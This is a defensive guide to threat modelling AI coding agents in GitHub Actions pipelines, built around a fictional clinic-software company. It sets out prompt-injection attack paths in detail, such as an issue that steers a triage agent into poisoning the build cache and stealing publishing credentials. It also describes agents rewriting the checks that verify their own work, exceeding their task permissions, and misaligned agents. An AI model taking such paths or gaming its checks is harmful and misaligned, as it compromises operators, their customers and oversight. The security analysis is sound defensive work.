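# Threat modelling for AI coding agents with write access to code, CI/CD workflows and deployment infrastructure

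## How an AI agent's change reaches production

An AI coding agent is software that uses a large language model to read a codebase, run tools such as a test suite, and propose or make changes with little step-by-step direction. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with chat assistants that a developer has to guide through each step. Besides application code, many agents can now edit the automation that builds and releases a product and the files that describe the cloud resources it runs on. A mistake by such an agent, or an attack on it, can therefore reach production, the live system that customers use.

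Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong in it and what to do about that. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, though some practitioners also use the word for the person behind the action. Most current methods follow four questions from Adam Shostack, who runs that consultancy. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), the first is "What are we working on?", which calls for a picture of the system. The second, "What can go wrong?", produces the list of threats. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", leads to controls, the measures that prevent, limit or reveal a harm. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", has the team check its own work. In Shostack + Associates' *The Four Question Framework for Threat Modeling*,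 he warns against rewording the questions, but the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* asks in the last one for a "good enough" job, which acknowledges that some risk always remains.

A coding agent can delete a database without any attacker being involved, either because someone gave it more permission than its task needs or because it pursued the task by means that nobody intended. Shostack's question, "What can go wrong?", covers these cases because it does not mention attackers. The beginner's guide explains the question in terms of malicious actors, which is too narrow for coding agents.

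### From task to production

Pellbrook, a fictional company, makes appointment-booking software for medical clinics. It develops the software in public on GitHub, where anyone can suggest a change, and runs a paid version in its own cloud account. Everything is in one repository, which stores the project's files and the history of every change to them. Clinics have asked for text-message reminders, and a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to add them.

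She types a prompt, a request in ordinary language. The agent loads AGENTS.md, an instruction file in which Pellbrook's developers explain how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Other products use a CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md. Then the agent works through the code. The model only produces text. A program around it picks out the passages that request a tool, opens the file or runs the command, and feeds the output back to the model as more text. This loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

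To add the reminders, the agent edits three kinds of file. It writes application code that composes and sends the messages. It adds a message queue to the configuration for Pellbrook's cloud account, along with a permission for the application to use the queue. It also adds a step to the build automation that includes the new component in the build. The agent saves these changes on a branch, a separate line of history that leaves the main code unchanged. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code, with a description, a list of the changed lines and room for comments. Claude Code writes the description too, as Watanabe and colleagues show.

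Opening the pull request starts CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automation that builds, tests, releases and deploys code. Pellbrook uses GitHub Actions for this. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists one or more jobs and the events that start them. It is written in YAML, a plain-text configuration format. Each job runs a series of steps on a runner, usually a new virtual machine that GitHub creates for that job. A step runs either a script or an action, a reusable component that often comes from someone else's repository. One pull request can start many workflow runs. The data behind *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) include 61,837 runs for 3,067 agent pull requests, about 20 each.

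A job needs a credential (a token, key or role) to act on anything outside its own machine, such as a repository, package registry or cloud account. GitHub issues every job a token for the repository, and the workflow file can expand or restrict the token's permissions. Jobs that publish or deploy need further credentials for the systems they change.

Pellbrook's main branch is a protected branch, which means GitHub blocks merges into it until set conditions are met. Here, the tests must pass and a reviewer must approve the change. The reminder change meets both conditions, and a developer merges it. The merge is an event that starts a second workflow, which builds the new version, numbers it and publishes it to a package registry. Clinics that host the software themselves will download it from there.

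The last step is the infrastructure update. Pellbrook describes its servers, databases, networks and access rights in files for Terraform, a tool that compares the files with what exists in the cloud account and creates, changes or deletes resources until the two match. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) point out in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* that, unlike an ordinary edit, an infrastructure change can open a network path, grant a permission or start resources that cost money once a job applies it. The agent on the laptop needed no cloud credential because it only edited a text file, and a deployment job with broad permissions over the account later applied the change.

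### Where the agent runs and whose credentials it holds

The reminder task shows one of the four ways Pellbrook uses an agent. The four ways differ in which machine the agent runs on and which credentials it can access.

| Deployment | Where the agent runs | Credentials within its reach | Use at Pellbrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | A laptop or workstation | Whatever the developer has signed in to | Larger features, such as the reminders |
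| Hosted agent | A temporary machine that the vendor provides | The agent's own access to a repository | Small bugs from the issue list |
| Workflow step | A runner | The job's token and any other secrets the job receives | Comments on incoming pull requests, labels on issues |
| Operations agent | A service with a standing connection to the cloud | A role in the cloud account | Alerts, restarts, changes of capacity |

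An agent running on a developer's laptop usually has the developer's own access. If she can push to the repository and log in to the cloud account from her terminal, commands that the agent runs there can often do so too. But she is also there to watch the agent work. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes work with an agent in the editor as interactive and dependent on the developer's active participation.

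A hosted agent works in the background and submits a pull request at the end. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes fairly tight limits on one such agent. Copilot can change only the repository that the user names for the task, on one branch at a time, with exactly one pull request, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. By default it can read context only from that repository, though a setting can widen this. GitHub said when it launched the agent that existing branch protections would still apply. Some of those rules, such as one that admits only certain commit authors, block the agent altogether. If the rule is of the newer "ruleset" type, an administrator can let Copilot bypass it, so a company's branch protections may not all apply to its agent.

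An agent inside a workflow may run without anyone at Pellbrook starting it. When a stranger opens a pull request, the event starts the workflow, and the agent reads the stranger's text while it holds the job's token. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in this position can post comments, run shell commands on the runner and, in some configurations, trigger further workflows. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) inferred the task for 9,265 workflows of this kind and found review in 38.4% of them and triage, the sorting of incoming issues, in 34.4%. Only 5.7% had the agent implement changes. However, assigning an agent only review or triage does not by itself limit what the token permits.

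Only the operations agent can make changes without going through the repository. It can resize a database or alter an access rule by calling the cloud provider's API directly, so the change reaches production without passing through a pull request, test run or protected branch.

Product names don't reliably indicate these differences. Claude Code runs on laptops and, through a packaged action, inside workflows. Copilot's hosted agent runs in an environment that GitHub Actions provides. Watanabe and colleagues note that Claude Code's tool connections let developers connect it to cloud services, and a laptop agent connected this way is close to an operations agent. A threat model therefore has to record the machine and credentials for each agent separately.

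### What an agent changes in a pipeline

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the developer's request, the instruction file, the source code and a stranger's comment all as text. Vendors train their models to give some of this text priority, which makes the models less likely to follow instructions in the rest but does not rule it out. A trust boundary is the point where data or commands pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. Isbarov and colleagues draw it between the operator's instructions and the pull request descriptions, issue text and code under review. At Pellbrook, a contributor could add a sentence to a pull request telling the reviewing agent to report no problems, and would not need a password to try this. The agent may comply, even though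 a human reviewer would find the sentence odd.

A conventional pipeline does not run the description of a pull request as commands. Careless workflows sometimes paste this text into a shell command, which attackers exploit, but that bug has a known fix. An agent that reads the description, by contrast, is installed to turn text into commands. GitHub Agentic Workflows also uses plain language to define the workflow itself. Developers write a Markdown file with some settings at the top and plain-language instructions below, and a compiler turns it into a GitHub Actions workflow that starts an agent on a schedule or in response to an event. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay et al., 2026) examined 1,248 of these files and found a median length of 556.5 words. Reviewers have to judge how an agent will interpret several paragraphs of prose, which a syntax checker cannot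 determine.

An agent's behaviour also varies between runs, whereas a script given the same input in the same environment will nearly always do the same thing. A language model typically samples each piece of its output from a probability distribution, vendors replace one model with another, and an early difference in what the agent reads can change the rest of the run. One clean trial is therefore weak evidence about the next run. Variation is not a reliable defence, though. When Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their attack scenarios five times, all the repetitions on GitHub Actions ended the same way.

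Tests, workflows and instruction files are supposed to constrain the agent, but they sit in the same repository as the application, so an agent with write access may be able to edit them too. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) describes the result as circular verification, in which the agent's code passes a check that the agent has just rewritten. This can happen before the change is merged. GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger takes the workflow file from the proposed merge, so an edited workflow can control the run that is meant to test it.

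Edits to agents' instructions can be deliberate and useful. Khelifi and colleagues describe three agent workflows in dotnet/runtime, the repository of the .NET runtime. One agent investigates failed CI runs every 12 hours and files issues. Another reads the issues and attempts repairs. A third assesses both agents' output and the maintainers' comments every day, then proposes edits to the instructions that the other two follow. After an attempted change to a cryptography test was rejected, the third agent proposed a rule that such cases should go to the people responsible for that area. The rule took effect only after human review. It tightened the agents' limits, but an edit proposed in the same way could loosen them, and human review is the safeguard against that.

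### How many projects this concerns

Researchers count the traces that agents leave in a repository, such as instruction files or signatures on commits. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found these traces in about 72% of projects created after August 2025 and about 26% of older ones (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*). Their sample excludes projects with fewer than 100 commits or 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks).

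Far fewer of the agents' edits change the pipeline itself. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 711,923 file changes by five agents in a dataset from 2025. Of these, 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files, but only 7,817, about 1.1% of all changes, were to CI/CD configuration. The paper's abstract gives 3.25% as the CI/CD share, which contradicts its results. The share of pull requests that changed a CI/CD file was larger, at about 7% (2,383 of 33,580). The pull request share is the better measure for a threat model, since a single altered workflow file can change what the whole pipeline does.

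Soualhi and Suleiman defined infrastructure more broadly, to include containers, cloud provisioning and automation scripts as well as CI/CD. Among merged agent pull requests from June and July 2025, about 4.5% changed both application code and infrastructure, as Pellbrook's reminder change does, and another 4.4% to 5.3% changed infrastructure alone. More than 70% of the pull requests that changed both included changes to CI/CD files.

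These figures describe the agents of 2025, and the volume has since grown in at least one area. Barrak and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests that change infrastructure as code. Agents accounted for fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and for 8,057 in May 2026, when the total from all sources was about 35,400. Over the whole period, pull requests in which only the commits identified the agent outnumbered those openly attributed to one, by account or label, by 2.6 to 1. A company that applies special rules to agent pull requests will miss many of them if it relies on the account name.

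Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub code search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referenced the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that referenced the Codex Action and 1,600 that referenced the Gemini CLI Action. These counts cover only the vendors' own packaged steps for running agents inside workflows. According to Ogenrwot and colleagues, vendors' actions fell from 73.9% of newly detected agent workflows in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026, as more developers called an agent from a script or used GitHub Agentic Workflows. Khelifi and colleagues found 4,533 GitHub Agentic Workflows files in 1,528 repositories.

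Ogenrwot and colleagues measured the share of repositories that have used agent workflows, which a raw count of files cannot show. In early October 2026 they cloned about 197,000 active repositories with at least 300 commits each, chosen regardless of whether they used agents. Agent workflows appeared in the history of 6,345, or roughly 3%. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. The researchers estimate that 44% of adopting repositories drop their agent workflows within a year.

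All of these counts use only public GitHub data. They exclude private company repositories, which hold much deployment code, and operations agents that change cloud accounts directly without opening a pull request.

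## Mapping the system and finding what must be protected

Pellbrook has 40 developers, who share one repository, and three agents that work without a developer watching. Agent A is the workflow step. Every hour it reads new public issues, labels them and writes a short comment on each. It has a shell so that it can try out bug reports. A separate job with no shell writes its comments on incoming pull requests. Agent B is the hosted agent and opens pull requests for small bugs. A developer chooses each bug and describes it in her own words, so Agent B never reads the public issue. Agent C is the operations agent and has a cloud role for restarts, capacity changes and a few access rules. For lasting changes, it edits Terraform files on a branch. It can also start a deployment from any branch, which lets it repair an outage at night.

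Pellbrook holds four credentials that an attacker would want: a repository token, a package-publishing token, a cloud deployment role and an API key for the language model. The company first needs a diagram of the system to find out which agents could affect each one.

### Drawing the system

*Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, notes that teams commonly answer Shostack's first question with a data flow diagram. Boxes represent people, programs and data stores, arrows show what passes between them, and lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has teams list their assets before drawing the diagram. For a build pipeline, drawing first is easier because several assets are files that few people would think of until they trace an arrow to them.

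The diagram has to extend well beyond the repository. The example coding agent in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) connects to a repository, a continuous integration system, a secrets manager and a deployment pipeline. Pellbrook's diagram also needs the package registry, the model vendor and the cloud account. A sandbox confines a program to a limited part of a machine. It can protect that machine, but as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, it may not prevent an agent from using a valid credential to misuse a remote service.

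Each workflow job gets its own box, because each has its own token and machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Actions as a shared trust domain, which suits predictable scripts, and gives this as a reason why agents change the threat model for automation. Pellbrook therefore treats everything in Agent A's job as within Agent A's reach. Four jobs matter most:

| Job | What starts it | What it runs or obeys | Credentials it holds |
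|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (Agent A) | A schedule, every hour | New public issues, AGENTS.md | Repository token for labels and comments, model API key |
| Tests | A new or changed pull request | Code and scripts in the pull request | Read-only repository token, cloud deployment role |
| Nightly release | A schedule, every night | Main branch, build cache | Package-publishing token, repository token that can create tags |
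| Deployment | A merge, or Agent C | Terraform files on the chosen branch, newest published package | Cloud deployment role |

The test job holds the cloud role because it also previews what Terraform would change in the live account. GitHub withholds such credentials from ordinary test runs on a stranger's pull request from a fork (a separate copy of the repository), but Agent B's branches are in Pellbrook's own repository, so this protection doesn't apply to them. The nightly release publishes a trial version and saves time by restoring libraries from the build cache, which holds files that jobs save for later runs. None of the other three jobs restores that cache. The deployment job updates the database by running a script from the newest package.

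The diagram needs one kind of arrow for authority and another for content. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates a delegation graph, which shows who gave authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which shows where content came from and where it can flow. A stranger who opens an issue doesn't appear on Pellbrook's delegation graph, because the company has given them no permissions, but the provenance graph has an arrow from them to Agent A.

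Two flows of content deserve a specific search. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), based on 1,033 AI-assisted actions, calls them Prompt-to-Agent and Prompt-to-Script. In Prompt-to-Agent, outside text enters an agent's prompt. In Prompt-to-Script, the agent's output goes into a later script, so outside text can influence that script too. Prompt-to-Script matters even when the agent has no shell. If a later step pasted the agent's suggested label into a command, a stranger could affect the command by influencing the label.

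Wherever an arrow crosses a trust boundary, someone has to decide what may pass. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that each boundary needs its own authorisation decision, because permission at one does not establish permission at the next. Access to a document, for instance, need not include permission to send it elsewhere. At Pellbrook, editing a Terraform file and applying it to the live account need separate decisions. Pellbrook skipped the second decision when it let Agent C deploy any branch.

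### Listing the assets

An asset is anything whose loss would harm Pellbrook or its customers. The harm depends on whether the wrong person reads the asset (a loss of secrecy), someone alters it (a loss of integrity) or people cannot use it when they need it (a loss of availability).

| Asset | Loss of secrecy | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Little harm, as the code is public | Clinics run altered software | Development stops |
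| Patients' appointments | Health details leak | Patients miss visits | Clinics cannot plan their day |
| Repository token | Its holder acts on the repository until it expires | Wider permissions give a job more power than intended | Jobs fail |
| Package-publishing token | Its holder publishes software as Pellbrook | A swapped token sends releases to the wrong account | Fixes do not reach clinics |
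| Cloud deployment role | Its holder controls the live service | A wider role makes every deployment more dangerous | Pellbrook cannot deploy repairs |
| Model API key | Strangers use the model at Pellbrook's expense | A swapped key sends prompts to someone else's account | Agents stop |
| Workflow files | Little harm, as they are public | Jobs run different steps or gain permissions | Builds and releases stop |
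| Instruction files | Little harm, as they are public | Later agent runs follow altered guidance | Agents miss project rules |
| Build cache | Any secret saved there by mistake leaks | Later jobs run altered libraries | Builds take longer |
| Release tags | Little harm, as they are public | A version number leads to different code | Clinics cannot fetch a known version |
| Terraform state | Passwords and the layout of the account leak | Terraform changes or deletes the wrong resources | Infrastructure changes stop |
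| Audit logs | Staff activity leaks, and sometimes secrets | False entries hide who did what | Nobody can reconstruct an incident |
| Review rules | Outsiders learn which changes escape review | Changes merge without approval | Urgent repairs wait |
| Agent B's host | Prompts and stored credentials leak | Agent B runs altered tools | Agent B stops |

The rows from workflow files down are easy to leave out because few of them look valuable by themselves, but other parts of the system act on them. A release tag is a name for one version of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it to a different version. Terraform state is Terraform's record of the resources it manages, and it often contains passwords in plain text. If someone removes a server from that record, Terraform stops tracking it and may create a second one.

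Review rules are assets too, and some of them are in ordinary files. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied approvals that cover only one file, such as a deployment workflow, when the run also reads others. In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 commits changed a file that the run reads, and 296 of these (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All 296 were part of ordinary development, but Hossen also showed how an attacker could use this gap. A one-line edit to one project's policy settings lowered the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from 1 to 0, and a check on the approved file still passed. Hossen picked the repositories to cover different ways in which one file leads to another, so 54.6% is not an estimate for GitHub as a whole. The findings are still reason enough for Pellbrook's entry for the deployment workflow to list the modules,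 scripts and settings that the workflow reads.

The machine that hosts an agent may give access to data from outside the current task. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe an authorised attack on a proprietary assistant for GitHub issues. After gaining a shell in its container, they could reach cloud storage with copies of the other repositories that used the assistant. Pellbrook's code is public, but a company with private code would have to count its agent vendor's storage among the places where that code can leak.

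### Working out effective authority

The asset table does not show which assets each agent can affect, and the agents' own permissions show only some of them. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers the actions a program may take on things it can access directly, while authority also covers effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

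For a coding agent, effective authority is everything the agent can cause to happen, including through other jobs that run or obey what it can write. Pellbrook can work it out from the diagram:

1. Write down the agent's direct permissions, including any that come with the machine it runs on.
2. Find each job or other agent that runs or obeys something those permissions let the agent write.
3. Add the permissions of every job or agent found.
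4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the larger set until a round adds nothing.

Let P(x) be the direct permissions of an agent or job x. For agent a, the starting set is E₀ = P(a). Each later set Eₙ₊₁ consists of Eₙ plus P(j) for every job or agent j that runs or follows anything a holder of Eₙ can write. The agent's effective authority is the set at which Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ. The procedure ends because Pellbrook has a finite number of jobs and agents.

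"Runs" covers code, scripts and libraries. "Obeys" covers settings, approvals and any text an agent may follow. If Agent B read the public issues, it could obey a comment from Agent A, and Agent A's effective authority would then include Agent B's. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats direct communication between two agents as a two-way link, even when one only delegates tasks to the other, because the returned results can carry instructions.

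#### Agent A

Agent A's workflow file lists the model API key and a repository token that can read code and write labels and comments. Agent A's shell also gives it direct permission to write to the main branch's build cache, which the file does not list. The triage job runs on that branch, and GitHub gives scheduled jobs there a token that can write to the cache. According to GitHub's documentation for its code scanner, CodeQL, anyone who can run code in such a job can steal that token.

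In the first round, the nightly release restores libraries from that cache and runs them. This adds the package-publishing token and the ability to create release tags. *Clinejection*, by the researcher adnanthekhan, describes this path in practice at the coding tool Cline. In the second round, the publishing token can be used to publish a package under any version number, and the deployment job runs a script from the newest package. This adds the cloud deployment role, and the patients' appointments and Terraform state that the role can reach. A third round adds nothing. An agent that Pellbrook installed to label issues has a possible path to all four of the company's main credentials.

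This path depends on the hourly schedule. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced in June that jobs that outsiders can start would get only read access to the main branch's cache. Scheduled jobs kept write access. Pellbrook's triage job counts as trusted because it runs on a schedule, even though outsiders wrote the issues that Agent A reads. If each new issue started the job instead, Agent A could not write to that cache.

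A path on the map may still fail in practice. Miller and Shapiro note that reasoning from permissions alone gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For example, GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, so an attacker would also need the nightly release's entry to have expired or been evicted. Parisel describes a similar calculation as a conservative screen and does not claim that every path works. His version leaves out links below a threshold that the organisation chooses, based on how far apart and how sensitive the connected resources are. Pellbrook has only four jobs, so it can keep every link and investigate each "maybe".

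The permissions in the finished set also need to be assessed together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* describes an agent that can read secrets for configuration work and open pull requests in outside projects. Each permission has a legitimate use, but together they let the agent publish a secret.

To see which control would help most, Pellbrook can remove one link from the map and repeat the procedure. Taking away Agent A's shell would stop it from reaching the cache, and through it the publishing token. Making the nightly release download its libraries afresh would also keep Agent A from the token, and would protect the token from every other job that can write to the main branch's cache, including jobs without an agent. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) warns that a compromised library in a locked-down job on the main branch can steal the cache credentials and spread to other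 workflows. The link between the cache and the nightly release is therefore the best one to cut. Agent A would still have access to its labels, its comments, the API key and the cache, but no job with valuable credentials would restore that cache. The nightly build would be slower.

#### Agents B and C

Agent B can write to its own branch and open a pull request. It cannot change workflow files because GitHub requires a separate permission for that. But the test job runs scripts from the pull request on a machine that holds the cloud deployment role, so the first round adds that role, which the agent can reach before anyone has reviewed the change. The best link to cut is between the proposed scripts and the role. Pellbrook can do this by moving the Terraform preview into a separate job that starts only after a reviewer has approved the change.

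Agent B can also reach the publishing token if a reviewer approves its pull request and someone merges it. Pellbrook should work out the set twice for any link that depends on a person, once with approval and once without. Isbarov and colleagues note that when a maintainer has to approve each run of an agent, refusing approval blocks the attack, but granting it restores the full exposure.

Agent C's own cloud role is fairly narrow, but the agent can write Terraform files on a branch and then deploy that branch, which adds the whole deployment role in one round. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls this privilege amplification, because the workflows an agent starts may have production credentials and network access that its own sandbox lacks. Goel also tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a scenario where pipeline scripts leak secrets, and recorded unsafe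 behaviour in all ten runs without a safeguard. Goel designed the scenario around such scripts, so the result shows that the path can work but not how often an agent would take it in ordinary use.

For Agent C, the link to remove is between unreviewed branches and the deployment job. If the job accepts only the main branch, Agent C can still propose Terraform changes and redeploy approved ones, but it cannot apply a new change on its own. Its direct permissions stay the same and may still be wider than its task needs.

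### How a map goes wrong

Copying the token permissions from the workflow files is the quickest way to make a map, but it leaves out parts of the system. For Agent A, the map would show labels, comments and read access to code, but not the cache or the release job. Agent C's permission to start a workflow would appear without the Terraform files that determine what the workflow does. The person drawing the map has to follow each reference from file to file, since one can lead to a second file and then a third.

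Listing the files behind a workflow takes more care than it seems to. Hossen first assembled lists for 30 workflows and similar starting points by script and by hand, then checked every reference. After the check, Hossen left 8 lists unchanged, corrected 12 and excluded 10, most of them because the list could not be completed. Coding agents can help draft these lists. Codex CLI and Claude Code included every file on Hossen's lists in 59 of 62 runs. But two of the other three runs listed no Terraform files for a Terraform deployment, and nothing in their output distinguished them from the good runs. Pellbrook should have a person check the list for any job that holds the publishing token or the cloud role.

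Another common mistake is to connect two jobs only if one starts the other. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that jobs share caches according to the branch or tag they run on, whichever workflow they belong to, and advises treating restored files as untrusted input. The triage job and the nightly release don't refer to each other, so the cache needs its own box on the diagram, with arrows to and from every job that can use it. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* shows that such a path in the repository of Angular, a widely used web framework, could be used to obtain the deployment keys for the project's website. GitHub's June 2026 change has since removed some of these paths, so Pellbrook should date its map and check it again when GitHub changes its rules, even if nobody at the company has edited a workflow.

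A proposed change has effects before anyone accepts it if a job runs the proposed code, so it is also a mistake to map an agent or contributor as harmless because it "can only propose" changes. The most serious cases involve the `pull_request_target` trigger, which starts a workflow with the main repository's token, secrets and cache access even when the pull request comes from a stranger. GitHub (2026) warns that if the workflow then fetches the proposed code, that code can typically run with all of the workflow's privileges. Since June 2026, the newest version of GitHub's standard action for fetching code has blocked common forms of this by default. The new default does not help with Agent B, because its branch is in Pellbrook's own repository and its tests receive the cloud role through the ordinary trigger.

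## Listing who or what could cause harm

Pellbrook's map shows a possible path from a public issue to the package-publishing token, but not who would take it. A stranger might steer Agent A along the path, or Agent A might take part of it without outside influence, and these cases need different controls. Pellbrook therefore next lists its threat sources, which are the people, organisations and agents that could start a chain of events ending in harm.

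### Six threat sources

| Source | Starting access | Intent | Knowledge | First thing it can touch at Pellbrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a free account | Can open issues and pull requests | Hostile | Public code, workflow files and AGENTS.md | The text of an issue, which Agent A reads within the hour |
| Contributor with write access | Can push branches to the repository | Hostile | The same, plus how colleagues review changes | A branch, whose scripts the test job runs beside the cloud role |
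| Thief with a valid credential | Whatever the credential permits | Hostile | Possibly little beyond what the credential opens | The service that accepts it, such as the package registry |
| Compromised supplier of an action or dependency | Its code runs inside Pellbrook's jobs | Hostile, though the supplier may be honest and unaware | The component, but often not who uses it | The runner and credentials of any job that uses the component |
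| Over-permissioned agent making a mistake | Its own permissions, including ones its task does not need | No wish to cause harm | The task and the files it has read, with gaps | For Agent C, a live server or access rule |
| Misaligned agent | Its own permissions | A goal or means that its operators did not intend | The same, and perhaps which checks apply to it | Any tool it already has, such as Agent A's shell |

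Published lists group the sources of harm differently. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* has five classes of adversary. Its "compromised insider" may be a developer who misuses access or one whose account was stolen. Pellbrook separates these because cancelling a stolen token shuts out the thief, while a dishonest developer can request another. The survey's "compromised agent" may be following text injected by an outsider or may just be unreliable. Pellbrook lists an agent following injected text under the outsider, because the outsider starts the attack and the agent is part of its path.

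An agent can exceed its task without anyone directing it to. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", and in one test the agent used a shell in four of ten runs although the task required only reading and writing files. That assumption excludes agents that pursue their own goals, so misaligned agents need a separate row.

It is better to base the rows on starting access than on job titles. Eykholt and colleagues use "GitHub Contributor" for someone who can at most view code and open issues. At Pellbrook, that person would be an outsider. They could plant instructions in an issue, but the assistant they describe read them only after a repository owner tagged the issue. Someone with write access could apply the tag themselves and also add scripts to the repository for the assistant to run. Agent A doesn't wait for a tag, so an outsider at Pellbrook needs no help from an insider.

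### When the attacker is an agent

Any hostile source in the table may use its own agent. In early 2026, for example, an automated account called hackerbot-claw attacked GitHub Actions workflows. Automation doesn't need its own row because it gives an outsider no extra permissions, but it does let the outsider work faster and make more attempts.

An agent can search thousands of public repositories for a risky workflow and act on what it finds at any hour. So Pellbrook can't assume that it is too small to attract attention, or that a mistake merged on Friday will go unnoticed until Monday.

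Unreliable attacks are also worthwhile when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose each issue an outsider writes has a 1% chance of steering Agent A. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not fully independent. The results of *GitInject* suggest that resending the same text gains little, but an attacker's agent can reword it each time.

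Most of those attempts may never reach Pellbrook. Eykholt and colleagues found that the GitHub assistant described its analysis in detail even when an injection failed, and that attackers could refine their text in their own repositories. Pellbrook's workflow and instruction files are public, so an outsider can build a close copy of Agent A and test injections on it. Limiting the number of issues per account would not affect this testing.

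An attacker's apparent lack of skill is a poor reason to dismiss a threat. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic had investigated over the previous year, and reports patterns that challenge the use of technical sophistication, or the range of an attacker's techniques, as a measure of risk. The analysis covers only attackers Anthropic knew about, but the finding is reason enough for Pellbrook not to rule out an attack path because it looks too hard for an amateur.

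### Writing a threat statement

A threat statement describes one way in which harm could happen. It names the source, the source's starting access, the path, the asset and the consequence. Pellbrook's first attempt was a bad one:

> Hackers could use prompt injection to compromise our pipeline.

The rewritten version covers one case:

> An outsider with a free GitHub account opens an issue that leads Agent A to save an altered library in the build cache. The nightly release runs the library, which gives the outsider the package-publishing token. The outsider uses the token to publish altered software, and clinics install it.

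| Part | Bad statement | Good statement |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Hackers" | An outsider |
| Starting access | Missing | A free GitHub account |
| Path | "Prompt injection" | Issue, Agent A's shell, build cache, nightly release |
| Asset | "Our pipeline" | Package-publishing token |
| Consequence | "Compromise" | Clinics install altered software |

Pellbrook can test each link in the good statement separately. If the nightly release stops restoring the cache, the path is broken at that link, and a developer can confirm this. Nobody can tell when the bad statement stops being true, because some form of prompt injection will probably always be possible. The good statement leaves out the wording of the malicious issue, which an attacker can change without changing the path.

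The same form works without an attacker: "Agent C, which can deploy any branch, tries to repair a slow database at night and applies a Terraform change that replaces it with an empty one. Patients' appointments disappear, and clinics cannot plan their day."

### Catalogues that help to find threats

Left to itself, a team tends to list the attacks it has already heard of. Five catalogues can widen the search.

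| Catalogue | Current edition | What it lists | Best use at Pellbrook |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | No numbered editions | Six kinds of harm | A first pass over every box and arrow |
| OWASP Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks | Version 1.0, October 2022 | Weaknesses in build and release systems | Jobs, credentials and packages |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | "For 2026", December 2025 | Risks from agents that use tools | Agents A, B and C |
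| MITRE ATT&CK | Version 20, October 2026 | Attackers' aims and methods | Deciding what to log and look for |
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly releases | Attacks on AI systems | Details of a path through an agent |

Two Microsoft engineers proposed STRIDE in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team considers all six for each part of its diagram. Because most of them describe outcomes, they can also help a team identify possible accidents. For example, Agent C's empty database is a denial of service even though nobody attacked it. But STRIDE contains nothing specific to language models, so a team that has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to discover it this way.

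The two OWASP lists are short enough to go through in a meeting. OWASP shows no release of the CI/CD list after October 2022, so it predates most coding agents. Each of its entries describes "the adversary motivation", so a team that follows them closely will think about attackers and overlook mistakes. OWASP (2025) published the newer agentic list on 9 December, and it was still current in November 2026.

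The two catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit, are much longer and concentrate on adversaries. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK that covers company systems has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Version 20, current since 13 October, added techniques that target or use AI, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. ATT&CK is too long to be a good starting point for a meeting, but it is useful once Pellbrook has identified an attack path and wants to know how to detect an attack that follows it. Pellbrook still needs to check the advice against the map. For instance, MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* suggests looking for unusual workflow runs that come from forks, but this would miss Agent A's runs, which start on a schedule from the main branch.

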